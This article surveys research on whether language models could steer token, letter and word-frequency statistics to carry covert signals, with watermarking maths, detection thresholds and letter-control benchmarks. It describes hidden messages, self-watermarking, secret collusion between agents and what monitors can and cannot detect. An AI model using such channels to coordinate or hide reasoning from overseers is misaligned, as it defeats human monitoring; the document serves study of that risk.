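# Can language models deliberately control low-level output statistics for covert signalling?

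## What would it mean for a model to signal through the statistics of its text?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could in principle carry information in how often it uses certain letters, words or pieces of words, while the text still reads normally. Suppose two models give the same advice about houseplants. One writes "Start with a large pot and water it about once a week", and the other writes "Begin with a big pot and water it roughly once a week". If "begin", "big" and "roughly" are on a secret list of ordinary words (called a green list in watermarking research), the second reply uses three listed words and the first uses none. One sentence is not enough to reveal a signal, since plenty of people write "big" for no particular reason. But if the second model keeps this up for several pages, anyone with the list can count the listed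 words and find more than ordinary writing would contain, while other readers see only advice about plants.

People who supervise AI systems rely heavily on reading what the systems write, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before they answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) responds to the concern that hidden channels inside normal-looking text could undermine this oversight. Whether a model could open such a channel depends on whether it can control the probabilities of its own words, a skill that good writing does not obviously require.

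### How a model produces text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers who use these systems. The model takes in the tokens so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *OpenStamp* (2026), a paper on watermarks for open models, sets out the chain: the model turns the text so far into a long vector of numbers, turns that vector into logits, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With a setting called temperature, written τ, the probability of a token *w* with logit $v_w$ is

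$$p(w) = \frac{e^{v_w/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{v_u/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. After the words "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens.

Ordinary software outside the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again for the next token. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes this sampling step as "external to the model". So a model can make "big" likelier than "large", but it cannot make sure that "big" comes up unless it pushes the probability of "big" close to 1. In that case "large" disappears from its writing, and the habit becomes easier to notice.

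The outside software can also change the probabilities before it picks a token. Suppose only two words are possible and the logit for "big" is higher by exactly 1. The software picks "big" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, it picks "big" every time. Operators often also limit the choice to the *k* most likely tokens (top-k) or to the most likely tokens that together reach some share of the probability (top-p). A model aiming for a 60:40 mix of the two words would therefore need different logits under different settings, and its input does not normally include those settings. Users do not always control them either. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* tells developers that this model ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value they send.

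Some points in a text leave no room for a signal. Anthropic's explainer *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example that "The weather today was cold and" can be followed by either "overcast" or "grey", while "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" can be followed only by "Mathematica". Entropy measures this freedom. It is the sum of $-p \log_2 p$ over all possible next tokens, in bits. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, the 73:27 split above about 0.84, and a certain next word 0. A signal made of word choices needs places where entropy is well above zero, so a chatty essay has more room for it than a proof, a list of dates or a block of code.

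### Letters, tokens and frequencies

"Control over output statistics" covers at least three abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

The lowest level is characters. A model could, for example, write a paragraph with unusually many of some letter. This is difficult for a model that processes text as tokens, because the number that represents a token doesn't directly show its spelling. Barolo gives this as the reason models used to miscount the *r*'s in "strawberry". *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests based on such questions, separates counting a letter from finding its position in a word. To signal through letters, a model would need some knowledge of spelling, which it has to learn indirectly, and the ability to use that knowledge while writing about something else.

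Token choices correspond most closely to how a model generates text, since the model assigns logits to tokens. The correspondence is still imperfect. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" share their first token, so the first draw doesn't distinguish the two actions. Synonyms that each take several tokens pose a similar problem, because the probability of the whole word is the product of the probabilities of several draws.

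The third level is frequency, the share of listed words in a long text or across many separate replies. Within one long reply, the model has its earlier words in context and can use more listed words in the second paragraph if the first had too few. It can't adjust this way across separate replies. To use "big" in 60% of a thousand independent one-line answers, a model would have to give it a probability of about 60% each time. A model that settles on "big" as the better word will use it in all thousand. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) compared the two situations on random numbers and concluded that models' apparent ability when they write many samples in one reply comes from conditioning on the earlier ones, and that they lack a genuine internal sampler. A balanced list inside one answer is therefore poor evidence that the same model could keep that balance across a thousand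 conversations.

### What a covert signal needs

For a statistical signal to work, the sender has to recognize the units that carry it. This is easy if a prompt lists twenty words, but much harder if the code splits the entire vocabulary in two by an arbitrary rule, because the model then has to memorize one bit for every token it might use. *LLMs have the capacity for self imposed steganography*, a LessWrong forum post about training a model to mark its own text, began with an arbitrary split and replaced it with one that followed the model's own internal representation of tokens.

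The sender also has to shift the units on purpose, and "on purpose" needs some care. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a useful line in a neighbouring case, the control of a model's internal states. In a trivial sense every model controls its internal states, since its weights determine them. The interesting kind of control responds to instructions or incentives. The same line works for output. AI models use the word "quietly" far more than one would expect, as Anthropic remarks, but nobody takes this for a signal. A shift counts as deliberate here if it appears when an instruction or a goal calls for it and goes away otherwise. That is a claim about behaviour, and it leaves open whether the model has anything like a conscious intention. (Telling the two apart from the outside is harder than stating the difference.)

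The receiver must also share the code. According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), both sides have to agree on the set of possible messages, a rule for encoding them and a rule for decoding them. They can communicate at once if they start with the same rules. Otherwise, they have to arrive at the same rules independently, perhaps through focal points, which are options that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to pick them. The more secure methods require both sides to share more facts, including the sampling temperature.

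Finally, the text must still look normal. Motwani and colleagues describe this using the cover text distribution, the range of texts that innocent communication would produce. A message that would very rarely occur in that range is suspicious. But whether a text looks normal depends on what the observer can measure. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* tested two detectors on a model trained to hide messages. The detector that used only features of the text reached an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The detector that used the model's full logits reached 1.00. Text like this could therefore go almost unnoticed on a web page but be fully detectable by the company that runs the model.

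An experiment can supply some of these requirements for the model, which limits what a success shows. In the first version of the LessWrong project, the prompt gave the model a scheme, a list of words and encouragement to use them. Success in that setup shows that the model can follow a code, but gives little evidence about whether it would find one or try to use one without being prompted.

### Marks, messages and coordination

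The simplest message a model could send through word statistics is that it wrote the text. In self-watermarking, a model marks its text this way through its token choices alone, with no change to the sampling software. The mark carries a single bit, present or absent, and the model can spread the evidence for it thinly over hundreds of words. The intended reader might be another copy of the same model that later has to judge or continue the text.

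Steganography is more demanding because it hides a message inside an ordinary-looking cover text. This message, or payload, can be any length. Motwani and colleagues require the receiver to do better than guessing, which means that the receiver's reading of the message, $\hat{m}$, must have positive mutual information with the true message $m$, written $I(m;\hat{m}) > 0$. The trained model behind the two AUC figures hides 128-bit secrets at roughly 1.8 bits per token, so each secret takes about 70 tokens.

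The test for covert coordination is what the receiver does. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as agents placing task-relevant signals inside legitimate messages to get around monitoring or the rules of communication. A single bit meaning "the other party is a copy of you" might be enough to change how a model acts. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation* bases its measure on the effect on the receiver. It compares how much the same text helps an agent that can decode it and one that cannot, and calls the difference the steganographic gap. Investigators can measure this gap without decoding the signal themselves, but they need a pair of agents that differ in little except the ability to decode.

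A model could learn this kind of coordination without anything resembling an intent to deceive. Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective into a main goal and side conditions, such as a penalty for breaking the rules. If collusion helps with the main goal and the penalty applies only to detected collusion, then secret collusion scores higher than honest behaviour, which scores higher than open collusion. Training that rewards the score would push the model towards secret collusion. Influence can also occur without any purpose behind it. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* is about traces in a model's text that people cannot see but that systematically affect other models.

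All of this is separate from the watermarks that AI companies now add. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would produce watermarked text, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* and stress that it leaves training alone and "modifies only the sampling procedure". A secret key and the preceding few words determine how each word is sampled, in place of an arbitrary random number. The probabilities the model assigns to "overcast" and "grey" stay the same. *SOLO* (2026) places this method in a family that replaces true randomness with keyed randomness, and contrasts it with an older family that shifts the distribution itself. In both families, software outside the model adds the watermark, so the model needs neither the key nor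 any skill at signalling, and the watermark is not evidence that it has either.

The practical problem is that the two kinds of pattern can now occur in the same text. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for Claude models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, though on six older models the mark may fail if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) described OpenAI's efforts as mainly about images and audio. A keyed watermark should not produce a surplus of any fixed list of words in varied text. But *SOLO* addresses repeated sampling, where responses that share a template can become statistically linked. An experimenter who collects a thousand near-identical replies to measure a frequency is sampling in this way.

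*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* examines whether a model can learn to generate watermarked text by itself. If it can, the watermark comes from the model's token probabilities rather than from the sampler. This borderline case counts as self-watermarking even though a human chose the code.

### Unaided, with a scratchpad, or with tools

Results on all these abilities depend heavily on what the model may do before it answers. In unaided generation, it writes the text directly. With a scratchpad, it writes out its reasoning first. With tools, it can send code to outside software, which runs the code and returns the result to the model's input.

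A scratchpad helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation. It can spell out a word letter by letter, draft a sentence, count, and revise. A scratchpad also changes when the model makes its choice. Gu and colleagues wanted to inspect the logits of models that they had asked for a random digit, but found that a model might already have chosen the digit in its reasoning, before the answer began. Probabilities measured at the answer would then reflect that earlier choice, so they turned reasoning off for their logit measurements. For covert signalling, a scratchpad has the drawback that a monitor who can read it may find the plan written down.

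Access to tools changes the question more. A one-line script can count letters accurately, and a random number generator can sample at any chosen probability. If a model with such tools hits a target of 60%, the experiment mostly shows that it can write a short program. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model that has to call a script for a basic random draw has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". That is a fair criticism of the model, but it matters less to someone worried about a deployed agent, which may well be able to run code to hit its target.

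Some cases fall in between. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random seed supplied from outside into a sample from a target distribution by reasoning alone. The models can even work through a simple random number generator by hand, though this is impractical for repeated use. String Seed of Thought instead has the model write its own random-looking string first and derive the choice from that. Both methods belong under the scratchpad condition, and neither is much evidence of what the same model can do when it has to start writing at once.

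## How large must a bias be before a receiver can read it?

However a model shifts its word choices, the receiver has to be able to tell the shift from luck. The usual way to calculate how large the shift must be comes from a watermark that software applies from outside the model. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each token, it works like this:

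1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software puts the token just written through a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
3. That number seeds a random split of the whole vocabulary into a green list, which gets a share *g* of the tokens, and a red list, which gets the rest.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token, turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token.

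The split changes from one position to the next, but anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild it from the text alone, without the model or the prompt. The detector rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens, *G*, among the *T* tokens of the text. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use about *gT* green tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Tg(1-g)}$. The score

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1-g)}}$$

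is therefore the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of *z* = 4, which unmarked text passes by chance about 3 times in 100,000. More elaborate statistics don't help here. As *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) points out, each token gives only a yes or a no and their order doesn't matter, so the fancier tests come down to the same count.

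### How much text a given bias needs

Suppose half the vocabulary is green (*g* = 0.5) and 60% of a 200-token text is green. The text has 120 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so *z* is about 2.8. About one innocent text in 430 scores that high. That might be enough for a receiver who has one text and already expects a mark in it. A monitor who scanned a million innocent texts at that threshold would get about 2,300 false alarms. Raising the threshold to *z* = 4 would reduce that to about 30.

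For a given green share *p*, the score grows with the square root of the length, so the length at which the average score reaches *z* is

$$T = \frac{z^2\, g(1-g)}{(p-g)^2}.$$

Text that is 60% green needs about 400 tokens to reach an average score of *z* = 4. At 52% green it needs about 10,000, because a bias one fifth as large takes 25 times as much text to detect. Around half of marked texts of these lengths will score below 4. Catching 95% of them at that threshold takes roughly 790 tokens at 60% and 20,000 at 52%.

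| Green share | Logit bonus needed if green and red start level | Tokens for *z* = 4 | Capacity per token | Capacity of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 10,000 | 0.001 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 60% | 0.41 | 400 | 0.029 bits | 5.8 bits |
| 80% | 1.39 | 45 | 0.278 bits | 56 bits |

The 80% row is close to what the real watermark does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated news-like texts of about 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and a bonus of 2. On average, 159.5 tokens were green, for a *z* of about 8.4, and 98.4% of the texts passed the threshold of 4. With a bonus of 1, only 76.7% passed. A 60% share is therefore a weak signal by watermarking standards, but it is still a large bias for a writer to produce by choosing words.

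The capacity columns answer a different question: how much could the sender say, beyond "this text is marked"? To send a message, the sender would favour green at some positions and red at others, according to the hidden bits. If each token lands on the intended side 60% of the time, the bit error rate is 0.4. Information theory gives the most that such a two-way choice can carry as

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

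which is about 0.029 bits per token at *p* = 0.6. So 200 tokens carry about 6 bits, enough to pick one message out of 64. Even that is a ceiling which only long and clever codes approach. A sender who simply spent a third of the text on each bit would get three bits across, each with about a 5% chance of being wrong. The trained model mentioned earlier, at roughly 1.8 bits per token, was doing something quite different from nudging a two-way choice, which can never carry more than 1 bit.

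All these figures assume that tokens are independent draws, and real tokens aren't. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a text that keeps repeating "Barack Obama". If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", every repetition adds a green token, and the detector could flag a human-written text. To correct for this, they count each repeated sequence only once. Ignoring such repetition can greatly inflate the score. If tokens came in clumps of four that always shared a colour, the 400-token text above would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tokens, and its true score would be 2.

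This matters more for a code like the houseplant example, where the same words are green everywhere. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the watermark in this way, using one fixed list for all positions. In its showcase example, the watermarked answer scored 11.1, but the unmarked answer scored −2.4, which independent tokens would produce less than 1% of the time. One example proves little, but we should expect large swings because a short answer on one topic reuses the same words. A receiver who looks for a 52% share must also know the normal share for that kind of text to well within two percentage points, or they could mistake the effect of the subject for a signal.

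### Text with little freedom

The bonus has almost no effect where one token is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 99% after "Barack" and is on the red list, it still has a probability of 93% after every alternative gets a bonus of 2. The watermark's failures in the OPT experiment fit this. A hockey report full of times and scores had a *z* of 2.4, and a passage that the model had apparently memorised from a news article had a *z* of −1.1. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the detector found the watermark in all the rest.

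For Google DeepMind's SynthID, *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) derives the relation exactly. The expected green share at a position is

$$\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_w p(w)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It comes to nearly 75% if the probability is spread over thousands of tokens, 62.5% for an even choice between two, and 50%, meaning no signal at all, if the next token is certain.

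*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a watermark that nobody can detect without the key and that survives the replacement of many tokens. Unless one made strong assumptions about the text, earlier schemes with both properties needed a substantial share of tokens whose entropy grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Ordinary language tends to have less entropy than that. The new scheme needs only a constant fraction of tokens with one bit of entropy each, in a long enough stretch of text.

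The software draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution and hashes each to 0 or 1. If the hashes differ, it outputs the candidate that matches the hidden bit. If they agree, it outputs either one. With one bit of entropy, the candidates are the same token at most half the time, and two different tokens hash to the same value half the time, so the hashes differ in at least a quarter of cases. In the remaining three quarters, the token matches the hidden bit half the time. The token therefore carries its bit correctly at least 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 of the time, or 62.5%, which is close to the 60% in the worked example.

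Fixed tokens dilute the bias. If only a fraction *f* of tokens offer that one bit and the rest are fixed, the overall match rate drops to 1/2 + *f*/8. A receiver who knows which bits to look for and counts matches needs 256 tokens when *f* is 1, but 25,600 when one token in ten is free. Ignoring the fixed tokens would cut this to 2,560, but the receiver has to know which ones they were. A reader with only the text doesn't know this, but another copy of the same model could work it out if it also had the prompt, which gives model-to-model signalling an advantage over ordinary watermark detection. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) describes a theorem with a similar implication. For a constant next-token distribution with entropy *H*, the best possible detection needs a length proportional to log(1/*H*)/*H*, which grows much more slowly as *H* falls than the inverse-square length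 needed for plain counting.

At the far end are fixed answers. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, note that a deterministic response has no room for a hidden mark, because any change to it would be noticeable. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) puts numbers on this. If a scheme leaves the distribution of whole answers unchanged, accepts a false-alarm rate α and must distinguish *M* messages, its best guaranteed chance of detection is

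$$\sum_x \min\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{M},\, P(x)\right),$$

where *P(x)* is the probability of answer *x*. Take a single message and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A prompt with one possible answer then allows detection 1% of the time, no better than a random alarm. An even yes-or-no answer allows 2%, and it takes a hundred equally likely answers to reach certainty.

Measuring a model's freedom to choose words one token at a time can understate it, though. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that tightly constrained tasks can still allow many different whole sequences. The next word may be nearly forced once a sentence is under way, but the writer could have started a different sentence. The paper's method can use this freedom because it generates candidates and rejects those that don't carry the mark. Fairoze,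 Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, spread each hidden bit over a block of tokens and add error correction to get through stretches with little entropy. Both approaches use more computation or more text to compensate for limited freedom. An experimenter can at least estimate this freedom beforehand. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025), for example, sorts prompts by the total entropy of the first 100 tokens, averaged over four sampled replies.

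### Readable to the receiver, hidden from others

A covert signal must be readable by the intended receiver and concealed from everyone else. Concealment depends on how far the distribution of marked text diverges from that of normal text, as seen by an observer without the key or list. One measure of this divergence is the total variation distance, *d*. If a text is equally likely to be marked or normal, an observer who knows both distributions can guess correctly with probability at most (1 + *d*)/2, which is no better than chance when *d* = 0.

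The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up over independent tokens, so it can measure how evidence of a bias grows with the amount of text. For a 60:40 split against a normal 50:50, it is 0.029 bits per token, the same as the capacity. Zhao and colleagues prove that their watermark keeps each next-token distribution close to the original, but with a fixed list, the small differences are all in the same direction and accumulate. At 0.029 bits per token, they total about 6 bits in 200 tokens and 580 bits in a hundred such texts.

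An observer who doesn't have the red list can infer it from the shift in token frequencies. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) gives an example in which "computer" is on a fixed red list, so the model becomes less likely to talk about computers. *TANGO* (2026) measured the effect with 200 texts from a language model that fills in masked words. Token frequencies in marked and unmarked text differed by a total variation distance of 0.340, where sampling noise alone would give 0.210. The attacker ranked tokens by how much their frequency had shifted and could predict the list with an AUC of 0.817. Every forged text built from that prediction passed the detector. The prediction improves as the attacker collects more texts. In a related test, the AUC was 0.738 with 25 texts and 0.806 with 100.

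*CHORD* (2026) found the same weakness in a model that generates images from a vocabulary of 16,384 visual tokens. The attacker counted tokens in 500 marked images and guessed that the most frequent ones were green. The guessed list overlapped the true one by 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Both experiments used strong biases, with logit bonuses of 5 and 4. An attacker would need far more text to expose a 60% signal this way, but the receiver would also need more text to read it.

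A keyed list avoids the shift in the totals. In the private version of their watermark, Kirchenbauer and colleagues choose the green list for each position by feeding a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. Nobody without the key can feasibly tell the function's outputs from random ones. "Big" might be green after "a" and red after "the". Over a long and varied text these biases largely cancel, so "big" appears about as often as usual. The receiver uses the key to rebuild the list at each position and still finds 60% green, with the same *z*-score as before. In *CHORD*'s image experiments, too, lists that depended on the preceding tokens left the total counts unbiased.

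But the bias is still there in each context, so an observer can collect every occurrence of one short sequence and tabulate what follows. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that mapping all the lists takes on the order of $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and *h* is the number of preceding tokens that set the list. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at *h* = 1 and 125 trillion at *h* = 2. Detecting that a watermark exists is easier. The tests in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) do it with prompts that leave the model little freedom, so that the same contexts recur.

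A changing list is not enough for full concealment. Christ, Gunn and Zamir call a watermark undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even after many queries of its own choosing. Their software leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the sampler's random numbers with keyed ones. It must never use the same keyed input twice, a condition that *SoK* (2024), a survey of AI watermarking, identifies as the key idea. To avoid this, the software leaves the start of each text unmarked and adds up $-\log_2$ of the probability of each token drawn. Once the total is high enough that the passage will practically never recur, it uses that passage as the seed for marking the rest. Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, extended the method from a mark to an arbitrary payload. Software that controls the sampler can therefore hide a readable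 message that is provably undetectable without the key, given standard cryptographic assumptions and enough entropy.

Concealing a mark makes it less robust. Christ and Gunn point out that changing one token in each seed removes this kind of mark, while one based on a fixed list survives such edits. They avoid the problem by using error-correcting codes that look random to anyone without the key.

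### What a keyed list would ask of a model

A model that marks its own text has no outside software to do any of this. A fixed list for 50,000 tokens takes 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes, which is little to store in a model's weights, and a short version fits in a prompt. But a separate random list for each possible preceding token takes 2.5 billion bits, or about 310 megabytes, and making the lists depend on two preceding tokens multiplies that by another 50,000. Memorising the lists soon becomes infeasible, so the model would have to compute them.

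For the pseudorandom function, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest AES, a standard cipher, or SHA3, a standard hash function. Both work through many rounds of exact operations on bits, and one wrong bit early on scrambles the result. At every token, the model would have to identify the last few tokens exactly, run the function on them with the key, work out the colour of each plausible next token and shift the logits by the right amount. In unaided generation, it would have to do all of this within the fixed amount of computation available for a single token, while also writing something sensible. Even with a scratchpad, it would need a fresh calculation for each token of the answer, although a code tool would make the whole task trivial.

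An undetectable scheme is even harder because it controls the random draw, which happens outside the model. A model could imitate it by computing the keyed random number itself, using that number to choose a token, and giving the token a probability near 1. The text could then look normal to a reader, but the company that runs the model could see from the logits that the model was giving unusually high probability to one synonym over others.

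A model could get past an observer who only counts words by using a function much weaker than AES, because any rule that varies the list with the context in a balanced way will roughly even out the word counts. But a rule simple enough for a model to apply at every token, whether from a prompt or from training, may also be simple enough for an observer to work out from a large sample of text.

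## Can models control the letters in their text?

A letter rule such as "never use *f*" fits in a few words, so it wouldn't require the long lists and keyed calculations that token-level watermarks need. A receiver could check the text by eye. But following such a rule requires information about which letters each word contains, and the token numbers a model takes as input don't include it.

### How models learn to spell

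Tokenization also gives the same word many forms. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" with capitals, a leading space or a punctuation mark, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 distinct tokens to cover them. "Apple" occurs 11 times in the same vocabulary. The model has to learn the spelling again for each version.

A model can still learn a good deal about spelling from context. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small classifier to tell whether a token contains a given letter from the token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it inside the model. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 66.7% on a small model they had trained themselves, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 84.0% on the larger GPT-J.

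To find out where this information comes from, they altered the training text. In one version, they replaced each token with its own fixed random string. This kept the grammar but broke the link between how words look and what they mean, so "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer resembled each other. The score fell to 53.8%. In another, they replaced every letter at random. The text became gibberish, but the score was still 58.2%. It dropped to 50.0% only when they also stopped using a tokenizer and treated whole words as tokens.

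Some of a model's information about letters comes from the tokenizer. The usual kind of tokenizer builds tokens by joining neighbouring characters in a fixed order of priority. If the rule that joins *b* and *c* comes before the rule that joins *c* and *d*, the tokenizer will tend to keep "bc" together and split after it. Which tokens end up next to each other therefore depends partly on the letters at their edges, and a model picks up some of this pattern as it learns to predict the next token.

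Larger models can use this knowledge to spell. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber 6.7B. Each prompt gave three examples of spelled-out words, then a single token of at least five letters to spell. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens entirely correctly, while Amber 6.7B managed 58.9%. All four models gave the correct first letter more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell at each later position but was still above 70% at the fifth letter.

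The embeddings alone couldn't explain this. For the three models with large vocabularies, a classifier could read the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but it did much worse on later letters, which became readable only deeper in the network. In Llama 3, accuracy on these letters jumped a little before the halfway point and kept rising up to the last layers. The models seem to reconstruct the spelling as they write it, with a full round of computation for each letter.

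When a model writes an ordinary sentence, it chooses between words like "big" and "large" in one step rather than letter by letter, and the letter that matters may be in the middle of the word. We should therefore expect rules about first letters to be much easier to follow than rules about letters anywhere in a word.

### Why the evidence on letter counting conflicts

Researchers have mostly tested letter knowledge by asking models to count. *CharBench* uses 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and four kinds of question, which models had to answer with only a number. Across seven models, average accuracy was 77.3% for counting a given letter, 48.0% for counting the distinct letters in a word, 43.6% for finding a letter's first position and 32.4% for finding its last. GPT-4o did best, scoring 89.5%, 65.5%, 64.7% and 63.1% on the same four tasks. The other models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5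 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B, so the results cover models from 2025 and earlier.

How the tokenizer split a word mattered surprisingly little for counting its letters. For GPT-4o, the correlation between a correct count and the number of tokens in the word was 0.01, while the correlation with the number of times the letter occurred was −0.34. Models did worse when there was more to count. Tokenization did matter for questions about a letter's position. GPT-4o made more mistakes when the letter was inside a long token, and no other property of the word predicted its errors as well.

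Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about counting. They had GPT-4o mini count a letter in random strings of *a* and *b*. The tokenizer packed two to four letters into each token in the plain format, but another format used punctuation to give each letter its own token.

| Counting *a* with GPT-4o mini | Letters packed into tokens | One letter per token |
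|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, direct answer | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 letters, reasoning first | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters, direct answer | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 letters, reasoning first | 2.0% | 56.1% |

The two studies make different comparisons, which probably explains most of the conflict. *CharBench* compares words that the tokenizer splits into more or fewer pieces, but the letters are hidden inside tokens in nearly every case. Zhang and colleagues compare hidden letters with visible ones. Their strings also aren't words, so the model had less chance to learn what the tokens contain.

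Counting letters also requires both knowing the letters in each token and keeping a tally. With short, familiar words, a model like GPT-4o mostly knows the letters, so its errors come mostly from the tally. With 30 or more letters and no scratchpad, the tally fails however the text is tokenized. The last row of the table suggests that tokenization becomes decisive once the model keeps the tally in written reasoning.

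Two training experiments fit this account. Rabe and colleagues built the spelling of each token into its embedding in a model of about 800 million parameters. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, so the missing information mattered, but most answers were still wrong. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of counting *r* without changing its tokenizer. On 7,790 other words, its error rate fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. Errors on *m* also fell, from 11.8% to 1.6%, but errors on *a* hardly changed. Tokenization makes spelling harder to learn, but a modest amount of training can fill a specific gap. If training rewarded a model for using a letter code, the model would probably soon learn to use it despite its tokenizer.

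### Writing under letter rules

Covert signalling requires a model to control the letters it produces while writing about something else. The widest recent test is *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). Vasileva tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each text, she gave the model a topic and between 1 and 12 rules from a pool of 36, then checked the result with a program. Labs have released stronger models since, so the rates below may understate what the newest ones can do.

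| Rule, given alone | Average compliance of 15 models |
|---|---|
| The first letters of the sentences spell a given word | 99% |
| A given word appears nowhere | 98% |
| Every sentence begins with a given letter | 93% |
| The ratio of vowels to consonants stays in a given range | 81% |
| A given letter appears nowhere | 47% |
| The initials of the sentences' last words spell a given word | 39% |
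| The text states its own word count correctly | 22% |

Models can easily follow rules about the first letter of a sentence, but a ban on one letter is hard. A model can avoid a word by lowering the probability of a few tokens, but to avoid a letter it has to know the spelling of every word it might use. Even knowing the spellings may not be enough. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a word can satisfy a letter rule and still get a low probability because its letter pattern is unusual.

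Both acrostics concern only the first letters of words, so the gap between 99% and 39% probably has more to do with planning and entropy than with spelling. A writer has many words to choose from at the start of a sentence. By the last word, the rest of the sentence has narrowed the choice, so the model has to plan for a suitable ending several words ahead.

If every sequence of letters were possible, a five-letter acrostic could carry up to 23.5 bits, about four times the ceiling for 200 tokens at 60% green. Researchers have tried using acrostics both as watermarks and to carry hidden reasoning. But the benchmark's hidden words are ordinary words such as "DREAM", which are easier to fit into prose than arbitrary strings. The message is also visible to anyone who reads the first letters in order.

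The 81% for vowels and consonants is the closest of these results to control over a statistic, but it is hard to interpret. If the range includes the ratio found in ordinary English, a model will satisfy the rule without trying. A subtle letter signal would need a small, steady shift, and rules that a text either satisfies or breaks don't measure a model's ability to produce one. Suppose a model raises the share of *e* from 12% of letters to 14%. If letters are treated as independent, the formula for green tokens gives an average score of *z* = 4 after about 4,200 letters, or roughly 900 words.

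Averages also don't show how much better the strongest model has become at avoiding letters. Vasileva counted the texts in which a model tried to avoid a banned letter but used it in the content itself, across prompts with one or more rules. Llama 3.1 405B did this 511 times, Claude 4.7 Opus 72 times and GPT-5.5 8 times, on nearly the same prompts. GPT-5.5 failed another 50 times by declaring the task impossible and using the banned letter while explaining why. The banned letters were the 5th to 15th most common in English, so the test didn't include *e*.

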